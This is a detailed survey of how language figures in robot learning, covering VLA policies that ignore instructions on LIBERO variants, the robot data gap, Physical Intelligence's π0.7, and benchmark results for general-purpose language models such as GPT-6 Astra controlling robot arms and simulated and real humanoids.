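Writing out reasoning also takes time. The robot maker Astribot found written reasoning in its Lumo-1 model slow, inflexible and hard to scale up. The model's successor, which the company describes in *Towards Predictive, Aligned, and Scalable Robot Learning* (2026), instead forecasts internally, in numbers, how the scene will change. Astribot reports that the new model beats strong VLAs on real tasks, but so much else changed between the two versions that we can't tell from this result whether written reasoning helps.

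### Does the policy use the instruction?

A robot can do what someone asks without relying much on the words. If a policy was trained only on demonstrations of people putting a mug in the microwave, it can repeat that action whenever a mug and a microwave are in view, whatever the instruction. Researchers test for this by changing the instruction and checking whether the robot's behaviour changes to match.

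Many of these tests build on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for one robot arm. *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026) compares two harder versions. LIBERO-PRO makes small wording changes, such as "grab the mug" for "pick up the mug", and also swaps objects or their positions. LIBERO-Plus rewrites the instruction more thoroughly, so that a plate becomes "the flat surface used for holding food". According to *SimpleMemVLA* (2026), LIBERO-Plus has 10,030 tasks with one trial each, and 1,537 of them test rewritten instructions. The others change things like the camera, the lighting or the arm's starting position.

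OpenVLA-OFT, an open-source VLA, copes with new wording much better on some tasks than on others. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports that it succeeded on 79.5 percent of the tasks with rewritten instructions, compared with 56.4 percent when the camera moved and 31.9 percent when the arm started in a different position. With rewritten instructions, it scored 99 percent on tasks that differ in the object to be moved, but 53 percent on the "goal" tasks, which share one scene and differ only in what the robot has to do there. A version of the same policy scores about 92 percent on the goal tasks with the normal wording.

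The split is much clearer when the instructions are translated. *When Does Language Matter?* (2026) translated LIBERO's English instructions into nine languages and tested two VLAs. On the object tasks, one of them scored 98.4 percent in English, 97.6 in French and 97.8 in Spanish. On the goal tasks, its score fell from 97.9 percent in English to 15.2 in French and 11.2 in Spanish. There are ten goal tasks, so it did little better than a policy that picked one at random. It most likely did well on the object tasks in French and Spanish because it could tell what to do from the arrangement of the objects, without understanding the instructions.

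*ProGAL-VLA* (2026) calls this problem language ignorance. In its tests, a policy given both the instruction and camera images succeeded more often than one given only the images, but changing the instruction had little effect on the policy's actions. Success on a standard benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a VLA understands requests.

Newer models seem to be better at following instructions that go against their training. Ai and colleagues tested this with π0.7, whose training data always showed robots putting rubbish in a bin and dishes in a tub. When told to do the opposite, π0.7 complied much more often than earlier models, which tended to repeat what they had learned. In another test, it had to move food from a microwave to a fridge after learning only the reverse. Verbal instructions weren't enough for this task, so a separate image generator had to supply pictures of what the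 scene should look like next.

### Language and video as starting points

World action models start from video instead of language, on the theory that a network that can predict how a cup falls has already learned something about gravity. For robot arms on standard simulated tasks, this choice seems to make little difference. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) applied the same training recipe to VLMs, video generators and image generators. On RoboTwin 2.0, the best score, 93.1 percent, came from an image generator. On LIBERO, the versions built on a VLM and on a video generator were each within 0.3 points of the best policy of their kind. But scores this close to the maximum leave little room for one starting point to show an advantage.

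Humanoids are a harder test, and the results conflict. *Z-sight* (Ye, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared five policies on tasks that combine moving around with handling objects. Each policy had ten trials on each of six tasks with a real G1, and four also ran on SIMPLE, a simulated benchmark.

| Policy | Starting point | Simulation | Real G1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z-sight | VLM that also learns to forecast | 81.9% | 44 of 60 |
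| Fast-WAM | Video generator | 66.0% | 32 of 60 |
| Ψ0 | VLM | 65.8% | 24 of 60 |
| GR00T N1.7 | VLM | 72.3% | 22 of 60 |
| π0.5 | VLM | not tested | 16 of 60 |

Fast-WAM beat GR00T N1.7, a VLA from the chip company Nvidia, on the real robot but lost to it in simulation. The real-robot gap was ten successes out of 60, which could be chance, and the models differ in size, design and training data as well as starting point, so the result is weak evidence that video is better than language. The comparison gives better evidence of how the VLAs failed. They often stalled after the first part of a task, such as picking something up, and none succeeded more than 32.5 percent of the time on the four tasks with several stages. Z-sight, which succeeded 72.5 percent of the time on those tasks, combines the two approaches. It starts from a VLM and learns to predict what its own vision network will output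 a moment later.

The clearest evidence that language can improve whole-body movement comes from Li, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Forcing*. They began with a world action model and added language only during training. A VLM received two images from a demonstration, taken just under a second apart, and described how far the task had progressed and what would probably happen next. It might note that the robot had grasped a handle, for example, and that the door was about to open. A text encoder turned the description into a list of 4,096 numbers, and the training penalised the policy when its own forecast pointed in a different direction:

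total loss = original loss + λ × (1 − cos(forecast, description))

Here cos measures how closely the two lists of numbers align, and λ sets how much weight the language gets. A small shift of the camera changes almost every pixel, whereas a hand making contact with a handle changes very few. A model trained only to predict images may therefore learn more about the camera shift than about the contact, which the description marks as the event that matters.

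With everything else the same, training with the descriptions raised success on HumanoidArena from 68.4 to 79.2 percent over 1,680 trials. On five tasks with a real humanoid, average success rose from 53.3 to 71.3 percent. The researchers also shuffled the descriptions among demonstrations of the same task, so that they still described the right task but no longer matched the images. Success dropped by 16 points, to below the level without any language, which shows that the content of the descriptions mattered. The versions trained with and without descriptions received the same instructions, so the benefit went beyond understanding requests. Success improved by 21 points in football but by only one in punching a bag.

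The same study shows that language pretraining doesn't guarantee better movement. Diffusion Policy, an older method without a pretrained language model, succeeded in 61.3 percent of trials, compared with 51.7 percent for π0.5. But in the original HumanoidArena results, which Liu and colleagues reproduce, π0.5 led by 53.8 percent to 46.7 percent. GR00T N1.7 scored 70 percent in Li and colleagues' tests and 30 percent in those of Liu and colleagues, who used half as many demonstrations. Scores from different studies therefore aren't interchangeable, even for the same robot and tasks, though comparisons within one study can be informative.

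### The 100,000-year data gap

Language models learned from an enormous quantity of text that people had already written, but nobody has a comparable store of robot movements. *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025) makes the widely discussed argument that, because of this gap, we shouldn't expect robots to improve as quickly as chatbots did. Ken Goldberg is a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and at the company Ambi Robotics.

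Van der Hoeven writes in *Humanoid robots are advancing but face a massive data gap* that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. Someone reading 250 words a minute without stopping would read 131 million words a year, or about 13 trillion in 100,000 years. By comparison, Z-sight learned from 4,731 hours of human and robot recordings, or a little over half a year.

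Robots do have far less training data than language models, but the comparison is loose. An hour of reading isn't equivalent to an hour of folding shirts, and the gap is measured against how much data language models received, which isn't necessarily how much a robot needs. Children learn to handle objects in a few years, but that may not show how much data a robot needs, because they also learn to talk in a few years, and language models needed far more language than a child hears in that time.

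Teleoperation alone would close the gap slowly. Ten thousand robots recording day and night would take ten years to collect 100,000 years of data, or 30 years if they recorded eight hours a day. Humanoids are also awkward to record with. Liu and colleagues found that their robot's joints overheated during data collection, which shut it down.

Simulation can easily produce enough data. At normal speed, the 200,000 simulated environments behind Figure's balance controller would generate 100,000 years of experience in six months. The problem is the quality of that data. *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026) discusses how physical work depends on messy details such as friction, and how a policy trained with the wrong friction may drop the real object.

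Video of people is another possible source of training data. Physical Intelligence reports that first-person human video roughly doubled performance on tasks where it had little robot data. Liu and colleagues tested a similar approach on a real G1, which had to pick up a cola bottle, carry it to a bin and crouch to put it in. After training on 110 robot demonstrations, the robot succeeded in 13 of 30 trials. Adding 400 recordings of people doing the task raised that to 18, and editing the recordings to replace human arms with robot ones raised it to 20. The improvement is plausible, but with only 30 trials per version, chance could account for much of it. Five of the final version's ten failures happened while picking up the bottle, when the robot tended to lose its balance, partly because of its heavy hands.

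Robots can also learn from data recorded on other robots. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 folded shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms in 80 percent of trials, although the company had recordings only of much smaller arms folding laundry. Ten experienced operators who were also new to folding with the heavy arms succeeded 80.6 percent of the time, though they would presumably have improved after a few shirts. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* found that data from other robots helped its humanoid more than any other robot tested, because so little humanoid data existed. A training method for transferring skills between robots helped the humanoid less than the others, possibly because its body is so different.

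π0.5 is the best evidence that robots may need much less than 100,000 years of data. After training on data from 104 locations, it did about as well in unfamiliar test homes as a version that had trained in those homes. This suggests that varied data can partly make up for having less of it, although the tasks were simple tidying and the robot still made mistakes, such as repeatedly opening and closing a drawer.

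Goldberg's own answer is "good old-fashioned engineering", meaning that people program robots to do real tasks instead of waiting for enough data. The Robot Report describes a companion article in which roboticists from MIT, Georgia Tech and ETH Zurich set out the dispute between this view and the case for collecting more data. Language pretraining is only partly relevant to this dispute. With it, a robot doesn't need demonstrations to learn what a funnel looks like, but it still needs another source for its movements.

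### π0.7 and the air fryer

A language model that can translate into French and write code can usually write code with French comments, even if it has seen few examples of this. Robots have been much worse at combining skills in this way, but π0.7 provides some of the best evidence so far that they can do it.

Its training data include failed attempts, slow ones and runs by earlier models. Copying them all would teach the robot bad habits, so each has text labels for its speed, its quality from 1 to 5 and whether the robot made a mistake. When the robot is working, the prompt specifies high speed, quality 5 and no mistakes. In a test with T-shirts and shorts, adding lower-quality demonstrations could make a model trained without the labels worse, but a model trained with the labels kept improving.

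This also helps with precise movement, for which demonstrations alone are often not enough. Physical Intelligence says it is relatively easy to get a VLA to succeed at a task some of the time but quite hard to make it reliable. The company addresses this by letting the robot practise and learn from its own mistakes. π0.7 matched specialised models that had practised making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes, partly because it had learned from their recorded runs. When the team removed the recordings of earlier models at work, performance fell on all of these tasks, especially in speed. The gain in dexterity therefore came largely from practice, and language served to label the recordings.

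The researchers asked π0.7 to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which they had collected no demonstrations. Given only a one-sentence request, the robot made a few false starts and completed only part of the task. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* simply calls this a failure. The robot did much better when a person talked it through the task with instructions such as "open the air fryer". The researchers then used the instructions from several coached attempts to train a model to give them instead. With that model giving the instructions, the robot did about as well as it had with a human coach.

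The robot could combine movements in a new order, but at first a person had to work out the order. Even so, talking a robot through a job takes much less effort than steering its arms through many demonstrations. A stronger language model could also help by deciding what comes next, which is the ability π0.7 lacked.

It is harder to say how new the task was. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that, after a long search of the training data, the team found two episodes in which a robot pushed an air fryer's basket closed, plus some related recordings from a public dataset. The VLM had probably also learned about air fryers from the web. In a separate experiment on short unfamiliar tasks, removing the most varied fifth of the robot data hurt performance badly, while removing a random fifth hurt it much less. This supports the idea that π0.7 assembles new behaviour from many loosely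 related examples.

Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they have so much training data that they can't always tell which tasks are new to the model. By their classification, π0.7 often succeeds more than 90 percent of the time on tasks it was trained on, and 60 to 80 percent of the time on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot.

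## General-purpose language models controlling robot arms

Even π0.7 depends on a very large number of robot recordings. In direct control, a general-purpose language model controls the arm without a trained movement policy. This hardly worked until GPT-6 Astra came out, and newer models have since done better. Attempts at tasks that need careful contact, such as plugging in a charger, still usually fail.

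### From camera image to joint angles

In Zhang and colleagues' control loop, Astra received images from cameras on the robot's head and wrists, sent a target for one or both hands, and received new images after the movement. It had no depth measurements or object coordinates, so it had to estimate from the images how far away a pair of scissors was. With each target, such as a height of 0.89 metres for the right hand, it included a short explanation.

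The calculation that turns a hand target into joint angles is called inverse kinematics. For an arm with just two joints that moves in a flat plane, this takes one line of school trigonometry. If the upper arm has length a, the forearm has length b and the target is x forward of the shoulder and y above it, the elbow has to bend by an angle θ, where

cos θ = (x² + y² − a² − b²) / 2ab

Suppose both parts are 0.3 metres long and the target is 0.3 metres forward and 0.3 metres up. The right-hand side is then zero, so the elbow bends by 90 degrees. The arm can do this with the upper arm level and the forearm upright, or the other way round, and the software picks one. A target 0.7 metres away would need a cosine of 1.72, which is impossible because the arm is only 0.6 metres long. Real arms have six or seven joints and move in three dimensions, but the principle is the same.

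Zhang and colleagues' software rejected targets that the arm couldn't reach, and Astra had up to 100 turns per attempt.

Looking again after every movement lets the model recover from some large mistakes. In one test, the researchers reversed the sign of every coordinate without explaining the change. Astra moved the hand the wrong way, then identified the reversal of forward and back when the wrist camera showed the near edge of the table. It picked up the scissors on its nineteenth turn. Astra succeeded in all eight scenes under normal conditions, all eight with the camera images upside down, and four of eight with reversed coordinates. The reversed limits in its instructions may have given it a hint about the coordinate change.

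Telling the model how far the hand has missed its target also helps. Wallstreetcn's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that removing this feedback on RoboColiseum, a simulated benchmark, reduced success at following instructions only from 90 to 80 percent. But the average number of decisions rose from 16.7 to 35.6, and the average time rose from 32.5 to 58 minutes.

### The record before Astra

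Butter-Bench, a 2025 benchmark, tested how well language models could run a household errand with a robot. The robot had to leave its charging dock, find a pile of packages and work out which one held the butter from clues such as a "keep refrigerated" label. It then had to find a person who had moved, deliver the butter and return to the dock. According to Digitimes, the best models scored about 40 percent and people scored 95 percent. The errand tested searching, planning and social sense far more than manual skill, so the models did poorly at the part of robotics that should suit them.

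The models were even worse at manipulating objects. In July 2026, Berman and colleagues had language models control a simulated seven-joint arm in the 40 kitchen tasks of LIBERO, such as putting a plate on the stove. Each model had 200 trials, and success rates ranged from 0 to 5.5 percent. Newer models got further before failing, more often reaching the right object and closing the gripper on it.

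The models seem to have struggled most with judging where things were. The researchers gave them a cursor they could move over the image from the hand's camera to get the name and distance of whatever was under it. This raised Claude Mythos Preview's success rate on ten of the tasks from 6 to 32 percent. A depth map of the whole scene, which contains much the same information, made little difference.

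Every language model succeeded much more often when it supervised a trained policy than when it controlled the arm alone. In these tests, a VLA called MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the language model could accept, edit or replace it. Every model still did worse than MolmoAct did without supervision. Mythos Preview was the best at direct control, but it reduced MolmoAct's success rate more than Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 did because it overruled good proposals too often.

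Supervision helped only on three new tasks that the researchers devised and MolmoAct never completed. Mythos Preview solved a significant share of them, though each model had only 36 trials. In July, adding a language model was expensive and mostly made a trained arm perform worse.

### GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo

RoboDojo is a simulated benchmark with 42 tasks for a pair of arms with grippers. Zhang and colleagues gave Astra 50 attempts at each task, 2,100 in all, and compared it with 40 specialised policies on the public leaderboard. Astra had an average success rate of 22.48 percent, compared with 19.34 percent for the best specialised policy, DM0.5. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, had 0.88 percent with the same tools and number of attempts, so the software around the model can't explain Astra's result.

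| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.00% | 2.08% | 2.75% |
| Generalisation to varied scenes | 30.50% | 10.95% | 0.00% |
| Memory | 38.67% | 47.44% | 1.67% |
| Several stages | 8.25% | 19.50% | 0.00% |
| Precision | 4.00% | 16.75% | 0.00% |
| Average of the five types | 22.48% | 19.34% | 0.88% |

Astra's first place depends on the mix of tasks. Without the open-ended ones, DM0.5 would lead by 23.7 percent to 20.4.

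The split is even clearer in the individual tasks. Astra completed an equation with the right block in 40 percent of attempts and lined up blocks as instructed in 50 percent, while no specialised policy ever did either task. But Astra built a tower in only 2 percent of attempts, compared with 79 percent for the best policy, and never inserted the tubes, which the best policy did in 59 percent. In a mahjong task, where the robot has to answer an opponent's tile with matching ones from its own set, Astra completed none of its 50 attempts, although the researchers describe one in which it chose the correct tile. The best policy succeeded in 90 percent of attempts.

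The comparison isn't quite even. Astra received a written description of each task and how the benchmark would score it, and nobody reran the specialised policies with that text. But Astra was not fine-tuned for RoboDojo in this study, while at least some of its competitors, including the π0.5 entry, had been tuned on the benchmark's tasks. Some of Astra's trouble with precision may come from having to judge distance from plain images.

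In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested Astra on four hard tasks from LIBERO-Plus. It succeeded in 47.5 percent of 40 trials with plain images, 60 percent when it was also given each camera's position and lens settings, and 67.5 percent with an exact depth map. Unlike the models that Anthropic tested in July, Astra therefore seemed able to use a depth map. The researchers also asked it to estimate distances from the images and camera settings. In three examples its average error was between 1.9 and 3.8 centimetres, which is small enough for dropping a block into a bowl but far too large for plugging in a charger.

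Distance is only part of the difficulty. The same team designed 36 scenes in which the instructions were simple but the movement was awkward, such as turning a long bar to fit it through a narrow opening. Astra succeeded in four of them. It often made a movement that was sensible in itself but blocked the next one. In another test, it opened a drawer to put a bowl away, but the open drawer was then between the hand and the bowl.

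The evidence on whether Astra can learn from an example conflicts. Zhang and colleagues showed it one solution to the same task in a different layout. Its success rate over 340 matched attempts fell from 22.9 percent to 17.9 percent when the example used images and hand positions, and to 12.9 percent when it was a written account. Zhou and colleagues found that success on five LIBERO-Plus tasks rose from 64 to 86 percent when examples combined video frames, written steps and recorded movements. Written steps alone also seemed to help. The second study ran 50 trials per condition, and Astra could often do its tasks without an example, which may have made the examples more useful. On RoboDojo, many failures come from the movement itself, and an example from another layout may also lead the model to copy distances that no longer apply.

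### When a trained policy helps

Hybrid control did not seem worthwhile in July, but it did with Astra. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, the Galbot team ran Astra alone and with π0.5 on ten RoboDojo tasks, using the same five starting scenes per task for both. In the hybrid version, π0.5 proposed the next 50 movement steps. Astra could execute up to the first 15 of them, or replace them with up to five of its own, before observing the scene again.

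The hybrid completed 24 of 50 attempts, or 48 percent, and Astra alone completed 13, or 26 percent. π0.5 supplied 85.6 percent of the hybrid's steps, but Astra contributed more to the result than its 14.4 percent share suggests, since the published results for π0.5 alone on the same mix of tasks come to about 16 percent. A few well-timed corrections, such as moving the hand to the correct object, can save a long movement that would otherwise have been wasted. However, the team had picked mostly tasks on which π0.5 did badly, which left plenty of room for any kind of help to improve the results.

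Two further sets of simulated tests show when the help is worth having.

| Test | Attempts per method | π0.5 alone | Astra alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo, two arms | 50 | about 16% (published) | 26% | 48% |
| RoboLab, one arm | 50 | 36% | 98% | 92% |
| RoboCasa, single skills from training | 25 | 52% | 28% | 52% |
| RoboCasa, longer tasks from training | 25 | 12% | 16% | 28% |
| RoboCasa, longer tasks not in training | 25 | 4% | 56% | 36% |

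On RoboDojo, the Galbot team used a version of π0.5 tuned for the benchmark's tasks. On RoboLab, which mostly involves picking things up and putting them down, π0.5 had no training for the tasks, and Astra did at least as well without π0.5. On RoboCasa, which simulates an arm on a wheeled base in a kitchen, the policy seemed to help with tasks it had learned and hinder new ones. The samples for each row are small, and the hybrid's lead over Astra alone across all 75 RoboCasa attempts, 29 successes to 25, could easily be chance. But the pattern makes sense, because a bad suggestion takes time to examine and may still mislead.

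A supervisor can also cause failures on tasks that the policy could have completed alone. On its own, π0.5 placed a mug in the coffee machine in three of five attempts. Astra failed all five attempts, both with π0.5 and without it.

### Hands with several fingers

A gripper can only open and close, so the model has to choose little more than the gripper's position and angle. A hand with fingers has perhaps 20 joints, and the model has to coordinate them while the object pushes back. The Galbot team tested Astra with such hands in simulation on ten tasks, including hanging up a mug and putting bread in a slot. π0.5 had trained on 100 demonstrations of each task.

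The scores are out of 100 and include partial credit for progress, so they are not success rates. The hybrid averaged 61.6, π0.5 alone 44.2 and Astra alone 16.6. When Astra worked alone, the fingers sometimes all closed at once and pushed the object away, or only two of them took the weight. Astra also misjudged results, for example by labelling an attempt to stand an egg upright a success while the egg lay on its side. In the hybrid, Astra supplied only 12 percent of the steps. Those steps clearly helped, but the finger movements came mainly from the trained policy.

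Turning an object within the hand was even harder. Each trial began with the object already in the fingers, and the goal was to rotate it steadily. A small policy trained by reinforcement learning only for this task kept a cylinder within about six degrees of its moving target 76.9 percent of the time. Astra, which set all 22 joints for up to a quarter of a second at a time, did so 0.51 percent of the time. With a rectangular block, the figures were 63.5 percent for the small policy and 4.4 percent for Astra.

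Astra held on to the block in all five trials, but its main problem was that it turned the block too slowly. To keep an object turning, some fingers have to let go and take a new hold while the others carry the load, and Astra tended to keep the grip it already had. The comparison with the reinforcement learning policy was hardly fair, because the policy was trained only on this task, acted at every step and had different sensor data. The result still shows how much a narrow, trained controller can do that a general model can't.

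Astra controlled fingers much better when it could write a program and practise. Zhang and colleagues had it write code that set 45 joint targets for two simulated hands at a piano, 20 times a second. After 33 tries, it played "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" with two hands at an F1 score of 0.902, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong and missing notes. A reinforcement learning player scored 0.886 in the same set-up. Piano keys are in fixed positions, though, and the program didn't transfer well to other music. When the researchers moved the tune up by two semitones without letting Astra revise the code, its score fell to 0.683, and it scored only 0.599 on an excerpt from a Chopin nocturne after 150 tries.

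### Real arms

Astra first became known in robotics for a painting. Williams reports that in the week after Astra's release, an OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and some brushes, and after five attempts it produced a good likeness of the Golden Gate Bridge. Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) puts the price of the arm at about $150. It also reports an early test in which Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its recess in only two of 20. This test tells us much more about what the arm can do than the painting, which somebody chose to post, because it counts the failures.

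Larger trials on hardware have gone less smoothly. Zhang and colleagues tried Astra on the real-robot version of RoboDojo and had to stop because it kept commanding unsafe movements, some of which damaged equipment. Nobody was hurt. Of the 33 trials they kept, one fully succeeded, at stacking bowls. Because the test was abandoned partway through, 3 percent isn't a fair estimate of Astra's ability. The unsafe movements are still important, because a collision that is harmless in a simulator can damage a real robot or its surroundings.

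Zhou and colleagues ran a small trial on a real robot with a wheeled base, two arms and simple grippers. Astra attempted each task five times without a demonstration and five times with one demonstration of a similar task.

| Task | No demonstration | One demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a block and put it down | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Pick up a mango next to a peach | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Fit a block into a tight cup | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
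| Pour a cup's contents into a drawer | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Swap fruit and vegetables on a shelf | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Total | 10 of 25 | 20 of 25 |

A gain of ten successes in 25 is unlikely to be due to chance. The mango was longer than the gripper's widest opening, so the hand had to turn and grasp it across the short side without hitting the peach. Astra never managed this without help. In the pouring task it sometimes kept trying to reach into the cup, and the demonstration showed that it could tip the cup instead. It still made serious mistakes, and in one attempt at the shelf task it knocked the shelf over.

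It was also slow. Some of the real-world attempts took about 20 minutes. In simulation, an average RoboDojo attempt took 28 minutes, more than ten times as long as with the trained policies that the team timed.

### The autumn's newer models

Claude Opus 5.5 now performs about as well as GPT-6 Astra on RoboColiseum, scoring 76.28 percent overall to Astra's 75.99. Wallstreetcn reports that the language models easily beat specialised policies at following instructions and spatial judgement. But all four language models tested did worse than a specialised policy called Paimon at tasks such as opening doors and pouring, so the weakness that Zhang and colleagues found in Astra isn't unique to OpenAI's model.

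Regular tests on hardware have also begun. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) mentions AA-Robotics v0.1, a benchmark the firm previewed in October with physical arms in its laboratory, as the forerunner of a simulated humanoid test. The widest comparison comes from Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), which combines results from many benchmarks into one rating, much as chess ratings combine the results of many games. The gap between two ratings gives the odds that one policy will outscore the other on the same benchmark:

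odds = 10^(rating gap / 400)

By this measure, GPT-6.2 Astra, released on November 17, has odds of about 100 to 1 of outscoring π0, the best policy of October 2024. The leader's odds of outscoring π0 doubled roughly every five months for two years, but since September they have doubled every five weeks. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, both language models, hold the top two places.

These odds are easy to misread, because a policy that completes 10 percent of a set of tasks will almost always outscore one that completes 1 percent, though neither would be much use in a factory. A more practical measure is the share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80 percent of the time. On the five benchmarks Playground has followed since January 2025, that share rose from 25 to 43 percent in three months. Performance on precision tasks has also improved, after the leading policies made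 no measurable progress on them in the year to August.

Real robots remain far behind. On RoboDojo-RC, which uses real hardware, the top language model fully completes about one in ten of the hardest tasks. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in model use. These figures evidently include failed attempts. If nine in ten attempts fail, a single attempt takes about three minutes and costs about $11.50.

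That also explains Playground's forecast that, if progress since September continues for a year, the top system will finish about nine in ten of these tasks, in about three minutes and for $12 each. The forecast is cautious in assuming only fewer failures, not cheaper or faster models, but very bold in extending a trend of less than three months over twelve. At the slower pace of the past two years, the top system would finish about a quarter of the tasks.

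### Is better reasoning the cause?

Language models have become better at moving robot arms, but more reasoning does not seem to be the reason. Many models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and developers can set how much. Berman and colleagues varied this setting and found that it made little difference to most of their robot results. With robot arms, it had no major effect on any Claude model, whether the model worked alone or supervised MolmoAct. It did noticeably affect Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.4, and across all the models, extra reasoning seemed on balance to hurt performance.

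However, GPT-5.4 benefited from more reasoning in the tests of legged movement. Mythos Preview's score at steering a robot dog varied by nearly 14 points with the reasoning setting and was best at the highest one. Longer reasoning may well help when a task involves choosing a route, but it is much less clear how it would help correct a gripper that is two centimetres out of position.

These tests change how long the same model thinks, so they don't show whether a model with greater reasoning ability would do better. They also predate Astra. Zhang and colleagues ran Astra at medium effort and Zhou and colleagues ran it at high effort, but the two studies differed in too many other ways for a comparison of their scores to isolate the effect of thinking longer. Berman and colleagues think the gains between model generations come from skills other than reasoning, such as better vision, more consistent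 handling of numbers and a better grasp of three-dimensional space. Williams noticed that OpenAI showed off 3D models of a house and a car transmission at Astra's launch, which fits this explanation.

Playground makes a more specific suggestion, that AI companies may have begun to train their models for robot control. It compared the robot ratings of 21 language models with their results on 13 coding benchmarks. Models with better coding results usually have higher robot ratings (rank correlation 0.81), as expected if models control robots partly by writing code. But GPT-6.2 Astra rates 382 points higher than its coding results predict, and Claude Fable 5.2 rates 190 points higher. By the formula above, those gaps multiply the odds by about nine and three, respectively. The gaps hardly change when general intelligence scores are also taken into account.

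Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the average coding percentile rose by 7 points and the robot rating by 317. Between two versions of Google's Gemini 4, coding rose by 20 points but the robot rating by only 70, so something other than coding skill must have improved in OpenAI's model.

The cause needn't be robot data. Training a model to use a computer screen or build 3D designs might also teach it where things are and how they fit together, and a coding benchmark wouldn't fully measure either skill. Playground says that the cause can't be determined from public results. Anthropic wrote that an earlier generation of Claude models made progress with robots without a concerted effort to improve it, but that statement predates Fable 5.2 and doesn't cover OpenAI's models.

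How much credit language models deserve depends on where Astra's skill came from. If it came from general training on text, images and code, robots will probably keep improving as a by-product of work on chatbots, at no extra cost to robot makers. If it came from large amounts of robot data, Astra is closer to a very big VLA, and further progress would be limited by the shortage of robot recordings that Goldberg describes. GPT-5.5's performance suggests that being a capable language model is not enough, since it completed fewer than one in a hundred RoboDojo attempts. The direct way to find out would be to test the same model before and after any robot training, which only the companies that build these models can do.

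## Language models controlling whole humanoids in simulation and in the laboratory

Unlike a robot arm bolted to a table, a humanoid has to walk to the table, stop at the right distance, lean forward without falling and keep its camera pointed at its hands. Researchers began testing language models on whole humanoids in earnest in autumn 2026, nearly always with Unitree's G1 and a trained whole-body controller. Results range from perfect scores to complete failure, depending on the task and how much of the work other software does.

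### Ten tasks for a simulated G1

In November 2026 Artificial Analysis previewed AA-Robotics-Sim, in which language models control a simulated G1 humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. Each model works as a coding agent that can write and run programs and look at images. For every task it gets five practice episodes, each in a new scene, and keeps only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempts the task in ten more scenes with different rooms, lighting and details, such as another melody or chess puzzle.

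GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. With partial credit, they scored 71.0, 57.5 and 53.7 out of 100. Astra's lead is probably real, but the gap between the other two could easily be due to chance. These figures are averages, and results differed greatly between tasks.

| Task | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to a goal | Arrive without moving a package | Every model, every episode |
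| Toy piano | The last key presses match the melody | Astra 10 of 10; most models in most episodes |
| Abacus | The beads show the correct sum | Astra 10 of 10 |
| Conveyor | The part sits fully in its cart, hand open | Astra 10 of 10 |
| Dishwasher | One dish rests in the rack, hands away | 5 of 90, all models together |
| Laundry | Every piece is in the drum | No model got a single item in |

Four of these tasks account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes. On the other six, which also include pouring water and carrying a box to a shelf, it succeeded in 21 of 60 episodes. A piano key stays in place while the robot presses it, so a program that has located the keyboard can work out the movements from there. But a dish can slip or turn in the hand, and laundry changes shape whenever the robot touches it. Astra fitted the part every time in the conveyor task, which shows that the models' trouble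 isn't with precision as such.

The perfect walking record probably doesn't show that language models have learned to balance a humanoid. In the earlier tests by Anthropic and Galbot, language models couldn't get a simulated G1 off the floor or generate a reliable walking motion for it. Every model walked without a mistake a few months later, most likely because ready-made software turned their commands into steps. If so, the result shows only that the models can find a way round a package.

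### Who does what on a real G1

Three projects have connected language models to physical G1s, and each divides the work differently. HomeBody, from Stanford and Caltech, used GPT-6 to control a G1 in an unfamiliar kitchen. The researchers packaged the robot's control software as a set of commands for the model to call, according to *GPT-6 丝滑「上身」宇树 G1，斯坦福把机器人控制链封装成了一套「专属 API」* on the Chinese technology site 雷峰网. In *HITCH*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a much smaller model to operate the body through detailed commands. In *ATLAS*, Ren, Yao and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 adapt the movements in a video of a person.

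| System | The language model decides | Ready-made parts supply |
|---|---|---|
| HomeBody | Which skill to use next | A memory of where things are, navigation, camera-guided grasping, whole-body movement |
| HITCH | Which points to measure, where to stand, how far to crouch and lean, where to put each palm | Distance measurement, joint angles, footsteps, balance |
| ATLAS | How to divide the video into steps, what object to look for, how to touch it, what success looks like | Movements recovered from the video, object detection, a walking planner, balance |

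HITCH gives its language model the most control over posture. The model, Qwen3.8-27B, picks a point in the camera image, and a depth camera returns that point's 3D position. The model might then set the pelvis height to 0.5 metres, tilt the torso forward and send both palms to the sides of a box. A planner works out the joint angles and footsteps, and a trained tracker carries them out at 50 Hz while keeping the robot upright. The model receives a new image only after the movement finishes, so it can't react if the box slips partway through.

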